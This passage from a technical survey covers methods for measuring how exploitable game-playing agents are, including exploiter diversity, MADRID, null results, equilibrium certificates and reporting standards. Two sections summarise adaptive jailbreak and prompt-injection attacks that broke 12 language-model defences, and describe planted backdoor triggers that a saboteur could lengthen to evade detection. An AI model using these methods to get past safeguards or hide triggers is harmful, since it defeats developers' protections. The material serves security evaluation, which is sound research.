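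The similarity rule can be too narrow. One exploiter shot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and the recorded average described only part of its behaviour. About a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle, so later exploiters could still earn rewards for copying those shots. An early version of the software also failed to record goals that the agent scored without shooting.

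The rule can also count one weakness twice. If the goalie leaves a wide area uncovered, the same shot from a spot 2.5 metres away counts as a new strategy. But shots from almost the same place can be very different attacks. Two of the exploiters approached one spot from opposite sides, one to take a backhand shot and the other a snapshot.

A gentler alternative is to pay a bonus for being different. The exploiter then maximises $W + \lambda D$, where $W$ is its winnings, $D$ measures its difference from earlier exploiters, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. Suppose that a researcher has already found the 0.6 weakness in the earlier example, and that the next exploiter could learn any of these policies:

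| Policy | Winnings $W$ | Difference $D$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Same attack with pointless variations | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.7** | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| Attack on the second weakness | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | **0.9** | 1.4 |
| Aimless play | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 | **1.5** |

The bonus leads the exploiter to the second weakness only if the weight $\lambda$ is between 0.4 and 0.8. With a smaller weight, the exploiter adds pointless variations to the old attack, and with a larger one it no longer plays to win. Researchers don't know the right range in advance, so it makes sense to try several weights. Only the exploiter's winnings count towards the lower bound, not the bonus.

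*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) adds the most different policy with a fixed probability and an ordinary best response otherwise, so no single policy has to give up winnings to be different. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small population together, using PPO and a reward that pushes its members apart. On tasks with image inputs, the policies performed about as well as those from standard PPO and were much more varied, but the tasks didn't involve exploiting a frozen agent.

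*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) rewards an adversary for moving away from its own past policies, which a second network imitates. This novelty reward helps a single exploiter explore, but doesn't by itself produce a collection of attacks.

Researchers can also specify in advance how the exploiters should differ. In *AED* (2025), a language model writes a reward function for each type of traffic accident, and a separate adversary learns to cause accidents of each type involving the driving policy under test. The attacks differ in ways that people can recognise, but the search may miss kinds of accident for which the language model wrote no reward function.

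### Difference in play and difference in payoff

The measure $D$ determines what counts as new. Researchers who train populations with PSRO, an algorithm that repeatedly adds learned best responses, use two main kinds of measure. *Behavioural diversity* compares how often policies reach each situation and make each move there. *Response diversity*, described in *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), compares the policies' payoffs against a set of opponents.

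Behavioural diversity and response diversity can both reward trivial differences. An exploiter that plays irrelevant moves in a different order scores well on behavioural diversity. Response diversity needs several opponents, because against one frozen agent each exploiter has only a single payoff, and two different attacks that each win 0.4 would look identical. Adding other opponents, such as earlier checkpoints of the frozen agent, could separate them, but an exploiter could then seem different just by losing to one of the checkpoints.

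Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, prove that a population with a wider range of payoffs isn't necessarily harder to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the only opponent in the set always plays rock. A population containing only the strategy that plays all three moves equally often always averages 0 against it, while a population containing rock and paper can average anything from 0 to 1. But the first population can't be exploited, while the least exploitable mixture of rock and paper, one-third rock and two-thirds paper, loses an average of 1/3 per game to its worst opponent.

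Yao and colleagues instead reward a new policy for its distance from the nearest mixture of existing ones:

$$D(\rho) = \min_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho(s)\,\|\,\mu(s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over all mixtures of the policies found so far, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of move probabilities. The average is over the information states that the new policy reaches. A policy that only alternates between old attacks gets no bonus, because it is already one of the mixtures.

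In Leduc poker, this version of PSRO produced less exploitable mixtures than the three other versions tested, over five runs each. In Goofspiel with eight cards, which was too large for the researchers to track exact exploitability, its agents won 58% to 64% of games against agents from the other versions. These results support using the measure in training. Like other behavioural measures, though, it could miscount the weaknesses of a frozen agent, because a new policy may be far from all the old mixtures and still exploit the same mistake.

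Variety among exploiters can also be superficial in games that aren't zero-sum. In a cooperative game, an adversary can ruin the result in many ways just by refusing to help, without exposing any weakness in its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that avoids such sabotage. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the method's adversary cut the reward from 240 to 4.6. One attack exploited the frozen agent's reliance on the two cooks always moving around each other clockwise.

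### Keeping the best attack in each region

*Quality-diversity search* looks for many good solutions with different characteristics. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides the possible characteristics into a grid and keeps the best solution found in each cell. It repeatedly picks a stored solution, changes it slightly at random, and stores the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution. For poker exploiters, the grid's axes might be how often they raise and how often they bluff, and the score would be their winnings.

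Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, used this approach to test TiZero, an agent for simulated 11-a-side football that had trained for 45 days. Their method, MADRID, searches for starting positions that TiZero plays badly. It uses 51 existing opponents (48 of TiZero's own training checkpoints and three simple bots that come with the game) and doesn't train new ones. For each opponent, it sorts these positions into a grid of 160 cells by where the ball starts.

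The score of a position is the opponent's average result against TiZero minus TiZero's average result against itself:

$$u(\text{opponent}, \text{TiZero}) - u(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero}).$$

A goal for the first-named team counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal within 128 time steps as 0. The best possible opponent would do at least as well as the one in the grid, so the true average is a lower bound on what TiZero could gain by playing a best response from that position.

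Random positions gave a score slightly below zero, because TiZero was stronger than the other policies. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker opponent did better than TiZero. The opponent scored a goal about 70% of the time. A simpler search, which kept the best positions but drew every new one from scratch, did nearly as well at first but later fell behind.

The positions exposed several kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot at its own goal. It was also poor at tackling opponents who ran slowly with the ball. Samvelyan and colleagues identified these weaknesses by watching the games, since the number of filled cells doesn't measure how many different weaknesses there are. Offside passes alone could fill ten cells if they came from ten parts of the field.

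The scores are noisy because each is an average over only four repetitions. Suppose two teams are equally likely to score from some position, and one of them does in every game. If each repetition consists of one game against the opponent and one of TiZero against itself, the measured score will be 1 or more about 14% of the time, although the true score is zero. If ten such positions are candidates for the same cell, the chance that at least one reaches 1 is 79%. Playing fresh games from the selected positions would remove this bias.

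MADRID's score for a starting position, even if accurate, applies only to games that start there, and some of these positions may never arise in a normal match. Its results therefore don't give a lower bound on TiZero's exploitability in the full game. To get one, researchers would have to train an exploiter that can reach such positions from the kick-off.

### Repairing the agent and attacking again

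If the developer repairs the first weakness, the next exploiter has to find another way to win. It still maximises its ordinary payoff, so nobody has to define what makes two attacks different. In the two-weakness example, each run had only a 10% chance of finding the smaller weakness. Repairing the larger one should make the smaller much easier to find if the larger was drawing exploiters away from it, but it won't help much if the smaller was simply hard to reach.

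If the repair is too narrow, this method produces attacks that differ only superficially. Repaired Go programs, for example, lost to slightly different rings of stones. The repair can also create a weakness that the original agent never had, so the researcher should play each new exploiter against the original before counting its attack among the original's weaknesses.

Fuchs and colleagues warn that rerunning RAID can't confirm that an exploit has been fixed. Their two runs found mostly the same strategies, but each found some that the other missed, so a rerun might miss a remaining exploit by chance. Replaying the old exploiter can't confirm a fix either, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make it fail even if the weakness remains. Playtesters had to check by imitating the strategy themselves.

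### What the collection leaves undiscovered

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, divide an agent's full exploitability into a part that the known policies can exploit and a part that they miss. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the average winnings of the best exploiter found so far in each seat, and let $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$ be what a best response would win there. The paper adds the two seats together, so its "exploitability" is NashConv in the terms used here:

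$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = w_1^* + w_2^* = \underbrace{(w_1 + w_2)}_{\text{discovered}} + \underbrace{(w_1^* - w_1) + (w_2^* - w_2)}_{\text{undiscovered}}.$$

The undiscovered part, or *discovery gap*, is how much more the best responses would win than the best known exploiters. Suppose that the two-weakness agent has the same weaknesses in both seats and that an exploiter breaks even once its weakness is gone. Averaged over the seats, the split is:

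| Frozen agent | Weaknesses that the exploiters use | Discovered | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Smaller only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Original | Larger only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Original | Both | 0.6 | 0 |
| Larger weakness repaired | Larger only | 0 | 0.4 |
| Larger weakness repaired | Both | 0.4 | 0 |

A discovery gap of zero doesn't mean that the collection covers every weakness. For the original agent, an exploiter of the smaller weakness adds nothing to a collection that already covers the larger one. That exploiter becomes useful once the larger weakness is repaired, because it is then the only one that still wins.

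Researchers can measure the discovery gap only where they can compute a best response. In Kuhn poker, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki tracked it while their algorithm built up a population of policies. They measured the exploitability of an equilibrium among the policies found so far. No policy in the population can exploit that equilibrium, so all its exploitability is discovery gap. The gap fell to about zero after roughly 20 best-response searches. A similar algorithm that gives every policy equal weight whenever it adds a new one needed about 55.

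In a large game, researchers usually learn that a lower bound understated an agent's exploitability only when they find a better exploiter. The paper's convergence guarantee covers only the exploitability discovered so far, so the algorithm could produce an agent that the policies it has found can barely beat, but that undiscovered policies can still beat by a wide margin.

### Dividing a fixed budget

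Training many exploiters on a fixed budget leaves less training for each. Suppose that a researcher can afford 10 days in total and that an exploiter needs a day to learn the basics of the game. After that, it finds the weakness at a constant rate of 0.2 per day, so $d$ further days succeed with probability $1 - e^{-0.2d}$. The best division depends on whether runs can get permanently stuck, for example on a mild exploit:

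| Division of the 10 days | Chance of success if no run gets stuck | Chance of success if half the runs get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 10 days | 83% | 42% |
| Two runs of 5 days | 80% | 47% |
| Five runs of 2 days | 63% | 38% |
| Ten runs of 1 day | 0% | 0% |

Vinitsky and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied the number of adversaries, up to eleven, while keeping the total number of training steps the same. They tested each controller on a one-legged hopping robot with altered friction. The average reward was 472 without adversaries, 913 with one, 1,598 with three and 1,565 with five, and roughly declined as they added more. They suspected that each adversary was getting too little training but didn't establish this. These adversaries helped train a controller, so the result doesn't mean that three exploiters is the right number for a frozen agent.

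One long run is better when the exploiter has to learn a difficult game before it can win, or when its winnings are still rising at the end of training. Ten runs with a tenth of the budget each would probably all have missed the cyclic attack on KataGo, which succeeded only late in training. Several runs are better when exploiters stop improving early and end up with different winnings, since some have got stuck. They are also better when the developer intends to repair the agent and needs attacks to test the repairs.

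A researcher who doesn't know which case applies can start several short runs and continue only the most promising ones. This can save a lot of computing time, but early winnings may be a poor guide to which run will succeed. For example, the exploiter that found the cyclic attack would have looked unpromising a third of the way through its training.

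## What a failed search for exploits shows

However a researcher divides the budget, every run may end with an exploiter that breaks even or loses. The search then gives a lower bound of zero on exploitability, which holds for any agent. Such a *null result* can still be evidence that the agent has no large weakness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find such a weakness if it existed.

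### Updating on a null result

The calculation needs a definition of "large", for example a weakness that lets an opponent win at least 0.2 per game. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the agent has such a weakness, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{weakness} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

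If a weakness is 50% likely to exist before a search, a failed search that would have found an existing weakness 30% of the time lowers that probability to $0.35/0.85$, or 41%. A failed search that would have found it 90% of the time lowers the probability to $0.05/0.55$, or 9%.

| Chance that the search would find the weakness | Starting from 50% | Starting from 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 95% |
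| 30% | 41% | 93% |
| 90% | 9% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

The last column might apply to a new KataGo network, since Tseng and colleagues successfully attacked every repaired version they tested. The failed chess runs of 2020 belong near the top row, because the exploiter probably never won a game to learn from.

Repeating a failed search with the same method adds less evidence than independent runs would, because the runs tend to miss the same weaknesses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has a weakness, and each run has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. Five independent runs would all miss it with probability $0.7^5$, or 17%, and their failure would lower the 50% to 14%. Now suppose instead that the method finds a third of all possible weaknesses 90% of the time and never finds the rest, which also averages 30%. Five runs then miss with probability 67%, and the 50% falls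 only to 40%, compared with 41% after one run. Following the first run with one run of another method, equally reliable on a different third, would lower it to 29%.

### Agents that resist an exploiter

Many researchers treat resistance to a strong exploiter as useful evidence. If the exploiter has beaten similar agents, its failure against a new one suggests that an attacker with the same resources would fail too. Ranking agents also requires less information than judging one agent alone, because $d$ doesn't have to be known if it is about the same for all of them.

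Some of the evidence supports this view. With the same method and budget, Solly's exploiters won far less against later checkpoints than against an early one. The repairs to KataGo also made the cyclic attack less effective and increased the compute it required.

The opposing view is that a better attack often overturns such evidence. At 4,096 visits, one exploiter won only 4% of games against the KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of repair, while another won 75% against the May 2024 network. Most of this apparent difference between the two programs came from the exploiters, since the exploiter from the ninth round, which had taken five times as much compute as the first, won 59% against the nine-round program.

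Ranking agents by their measured exploitability is reasonable only when the exploiters use the same method and budget. Even then, the ranking may reflect which agents' weaknesses that method finds most easily, and it can't show that the top-ranked agent is safe.

### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

Adversarial machine learning, which studies deliberate attacks on learned systems, has a long record of such collapses. Much of the early work concerned adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. They cite similar failures in defences against hidden triggers and corrupted training data, and in methods for removing information from a model.

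Nasr and colleagues then tested 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which text from a third party, such as a web page, makes the model act against its user. The developers had mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose attack algorithms on a small budget. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

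The new attacks were *adaptive*, meaning the attackers chose and tuned them for each defence. One method used reinforcement learning to train a language model that proposed attacks and received a score after each attempt. Others used gradients or an evolutionary search, and over 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

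Two of the defences changed the prompt to emphasise the user's own instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers also found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

Testing with a fixed list of attacks is like replaying an old exploiter against a repaired Go program, while an adaptive attack is like training a new exploiter against the frozen agent. The original evaluations had only a small chance $d$ of finding a weakness, so by the formula above they should have changed anyone's beliefs only slightly. The developers mistakenly treated $d$ as large.

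The 12 defences were not a random sample, so the results don't show what share of all defences would fail. Nasr and colleagues also didn't try to measure how much harder each defence made an attack. They assumed an attacker with large resources and argue that a defence is not secure in any strong sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Someone who expects only weaker attackers may still care how much harder a defence makes an attack. For them, a null result at a stated budget is useful even if an attack with a larger budget would succeed.

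### Planted triggers

Some agents may contain a deliberately planted weakness, such as a *BACKDOORL* trigger, a series of opponent moves that makes the agent play to lose. If the moves are so bad that no sensible player would make them together, the agent's record in ordinary games will be the same with or without the trigger. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the agent had such a trigger should then still think so after a million ordinary games.

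Training an exploiter helps only if the trigger is short or the exploiter gets some reward along the way. With five options per move, finding a 12-move trigger by random play takes about 244 million games on average. An exploiter that played 10 million random games would have a 4% chance of finding it, so a failed search would lower the probability that such a trigger exists from 50% to 49%. A 40-move trigger would take about 10<sup>28</sup> games to find.

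Natural weaknesses can be as hard to reach as planted ones, but nobody has chosen them to defeat a test. A saboteur who knows the exploiter's budget can make the trigger longer. *PolicyCleanse* relied on knowing how a triggered agent behaves to detect sabotaged agents, and a saboteur could change that behavior too. For an agent from an untrusted source, the starting probability $p$ therefore matters more than the search. This probability depends on who trained the agent and who had access to its training data and weights.

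### Match records of superhuman agents

Developers of superhuman game agents usually evaluate them by match records instead of training exploiters against them. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent for an online war game in which two players expand across a grid and see only the squares near their own territory. They froze one checkpoint and entered it in the public rankings for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly tables. Including later games, it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18.

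This is strong evidence that the agent plays better than people. It is weaker evidence about exploitability, since Straka and colleagues did not train an exploiter. The opponent who lost 189–67 won 26% of the games, which gives an uninformative lower bound of −0.48. Over those 256 games, that player had many chances to find a repeatable exploit against an unchanging policy. The top two players won only three of 15 games played after the two-month period, so there is little sign that they had found one. But each turn lasts half a second, so a person would find it hard to carry out an exploit that requires a long, precise plan.

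A trained exploiter wouldn't have this difficulty, and a first attempt would have needed little compute. The agent took 672 GPU-hours to train, and Straka and colleagues ran 20 experiments of 24 GPU-hours each to compare training settings. Training an exploiter for 24 GPU-hours would have taken less than 4% of the compute used to train the agent, although failing to find an exploit in such a short run would have been weak evidence that the agent was hard to exploit.

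Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, tested their agent, Ataraxos, in a way that encouraged its opponent to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the other can't see. Its opponent was Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, spread 20 games over three weeks, and paid him a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

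A champion with time to prepare would probably notice simple habits, such as always hiding an important piece in the same area. Results from Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side, support this reading. Niemeijer first played 50 games against the agent without its search and lost 26–21, with three draws. He then lost 31–14, with five draws, to the version with search, even though it arranged its pieces the same way and he had had 50 games to study those arrangements.

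Champions are less likely to find weaknesses that require strange play. Professionals used KataGo for years before a learned exploiter revealed the cyclic attack. The Ataraxos paper reports no trained exploiter in its main text or methods, and the match results don't show whether Ataraxos has a similar blind spot. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, and the researchers have published their code, so other groups could afford to look for such a blind spot.

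Even as evidence of playing strength, a match record depends on who the opponents were and what they knew. Google DeepMind (2022) announced that its Stratego agent, DeepNash, had ranked in the all-time top three on the online platform Gravon. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer said he would expect DeepNash to do very well at a World Championship. At a demonstration during the 2023 championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

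Sokota and colleagues explain why the online record of 42 wins in 50 games was weak evidence. Most strong players had left Gravon by then. The remaining opponents didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes programs make. They also didn't know that its policy was fixed, which meant that a trick that worked once would probably work again.

The claim that Obscuro is superhuman at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, is also based on matches. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports that Obscuro's opponents included the previous best program and the world's best human player.

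### An opponent that sees everything

A guarantee requires an upper bound on exploitability. One way to get it is to calculate the most that an opponent could win if it could see all the hidden information. Such an opponent can always ignore what it shouldn't know and play a legal best response. If $\sigma_i$ ranges over policies that may depend on the full history $h$, then

$$u_i\big(b_i(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}\big) \le \max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

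Averaging the right-hand side over both seats gives an upper bound on exploitability, provided the researcher computes the maximum exactly or overestimates it. A *trained* opponent that sees everything may fall short of the maximum, and its winnings are then neither an upper nor a lower bound.

In card games, sampling makes the calculation easier. The researcher deals all the cards in advance, shows them to the opponent, and works out the most that this opponent could win from the frozen agent on that deal. The average over many random deals estimates an upper bound on exploitability, with an ordinary margin of error. Each deal still requires a search through all the opponent's possible bets, and no-limit hold'em has far too many to search. Go has no hidden information, so the bound is exact but no easier to compute than a best response.

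An upper bound computed by letting the opponent see hidden information is often too loose to be useful. Against a player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally, an opponent who sees the hidden move wins every time, so the upper bound is 1 even though the true exploitability is 0.

Goofspiel gives a larger example. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) uses a version in which the second player sees each bid before answering. With six cards and prizes worth 1 to 6 points, the second player can answer every bid from 1 to 5 with the next higher card, and the 6 with the 1. This loses only one prize, worth at most 6 of the 21 points, so the second player always wins by at least 9. The upper bound therefore can't fall below 9 points for any agent, although a perfect player of ordinary Goofspiel has an exploitability of zero.

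The method works better when hidden information has little effect on the result. If even an opponent that sees everything can win only a little, the agent must be hard to exploit.

### Equilibrium certificates

Zhang and Sandholm's paper describes another approach, which keeps the normal rules about who can see what but explores only part of the game tree. Wherever the exploration stops, the researcher records the lowest and highest payoffs that could still follow. Call player 1's expected payoff $\alpha$ if every unexplored branch pays its lowest value, and $\beta$ if every one pays its highest. For policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

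$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) \le \max_{\pi_1'} \beta(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} \alpha(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

Each player's best response is therefore calculated as if the unexplored branches were as good as possible for that player. The explored part of the tree, together with the two policies, is a *certificate*. Anyone can check it in time proportional to its size, without looking at the rest of the game.

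Suppose payoffs range from −1 to 1, and an opponent can earn at most 0.1 per game in the explored part. If the frozen agent moves into the unexplored part 2% of the time, the most the opponent could earn rises to $0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 1 = 0.118$. But if the opponent can choose to enter the unexplored part, the maximum rises to 1. A useful certificate therefore has to cover nearly everything an opponent might try, including moves that ordinary opponents never make.

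Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm builds its own policies along with the certificate. It solves the explored part of the game tree once with the lowest payoffs and once with the highest, then extends the tree where the optimistic solutions lead. In their tests, it found exact equilibria, with a NashConv of zero. It explored 13.3% of six-card Goofspiel, which has about 2 million positions, and 9.4% of a larger version of Leduc poker with 13 card ranks and 3.6 million positions. Within each family of games, the share it explored fell as the game grew.

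This isn't enough for the largest games. In a game with a regular structure and no chance events or hidden information, a certificate must cover roughly the square root of the number of positions in the tree. For Go, that is more than 10<sup>85</sup>. Hidden information can force a certificate to cover even more of the tree. Zhang and Sandholm prove that in one repeated coin-matching game, where only one player learns the result of each round, an accurate certificate must cover nearly all of it.

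Certifying an existing neural network is also harder than building a new policy, because a network usually gives every legal move some probability and a certificate with no gaps would have to follow all of them. The paper leaves open how to find the smallest explored part of the game that verifies a given pair of policies.

*Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) extends the method to simulators that can only play games from the beginning. The algorithm estimates the probabilities of chance events from experience and widens the payoff limits to allow for error, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

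These margins start out wide. In a two-player game with 50 two-outcome chance events explored so far, the paper's formula gives an event seen 100 times in 1,000 games a margin on each side equal to 31% of the range of payoffs that could follow. Zhang and Sandholm also prove that no method of this kind can guarantee a gap that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\log t / t}$ after $t$ games, so halving the guaranteed gap takes somewhat more than four times as many games.

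### Reporting a null result

For most large agents, neither kind of upper bound is practical, so a developer can offer only a null result. Readers can estimate $d$ for themselves only if the report describes the search in detail.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Access | What the exploiter could learn about the agent, and the exact version and search settings it faced |
| Budget | Games and computing time for all runs, including failed ones, and how this compares with the agent's own training |
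| Methods | Algorithms, starting points, rewards, any curriculum, the number of runs, and whether people also looked for exploits |
| Checks passed | Results in games with exact answers, planted weaknesses found and missed, and whether the exploiter did at least as well as a copy of the agent |
| Largest loss that the search could have missed | The best available upper bound on exploitability minus the lower bound found |

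Nasr and colleagues' three levels of access also apply to games. At the lowest level, the exploiter sees only the agent's moves. At the next, it can also query the probability of each move, as ISMCTS-BR does. At the highest, it can read the agent's weights and internal state, though in games with hidden information it must not learn the agent's cards. If an exploiter with the lowest level of access finds no exploit, that is only weak evidence that one with more access would also fail.

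Without a computed upper bound, the search could have missed a loss as large as the rules allow. In Go, that is 1 per game, because a better exploiter might win every game even if this one never does. In no-limit hold'em with 200 big blinds per player, it is 200,000 mbb/h. These figures are large, but if they are left out, readers may mistake the exploiter's low winnings for the agent's exploitability.

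The report can add a narrower statement based on its checks, such as "the search found nine of ten planted weaknesses worth at least 0.2 per game". With only ten tests, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the detection rate is about 61%. At that rate, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that such a weakness exists from 50% to 28%, compared with 9% if the true rate is 90%. Both results hold only if real weaknesses are as easy to find as the planted ones.
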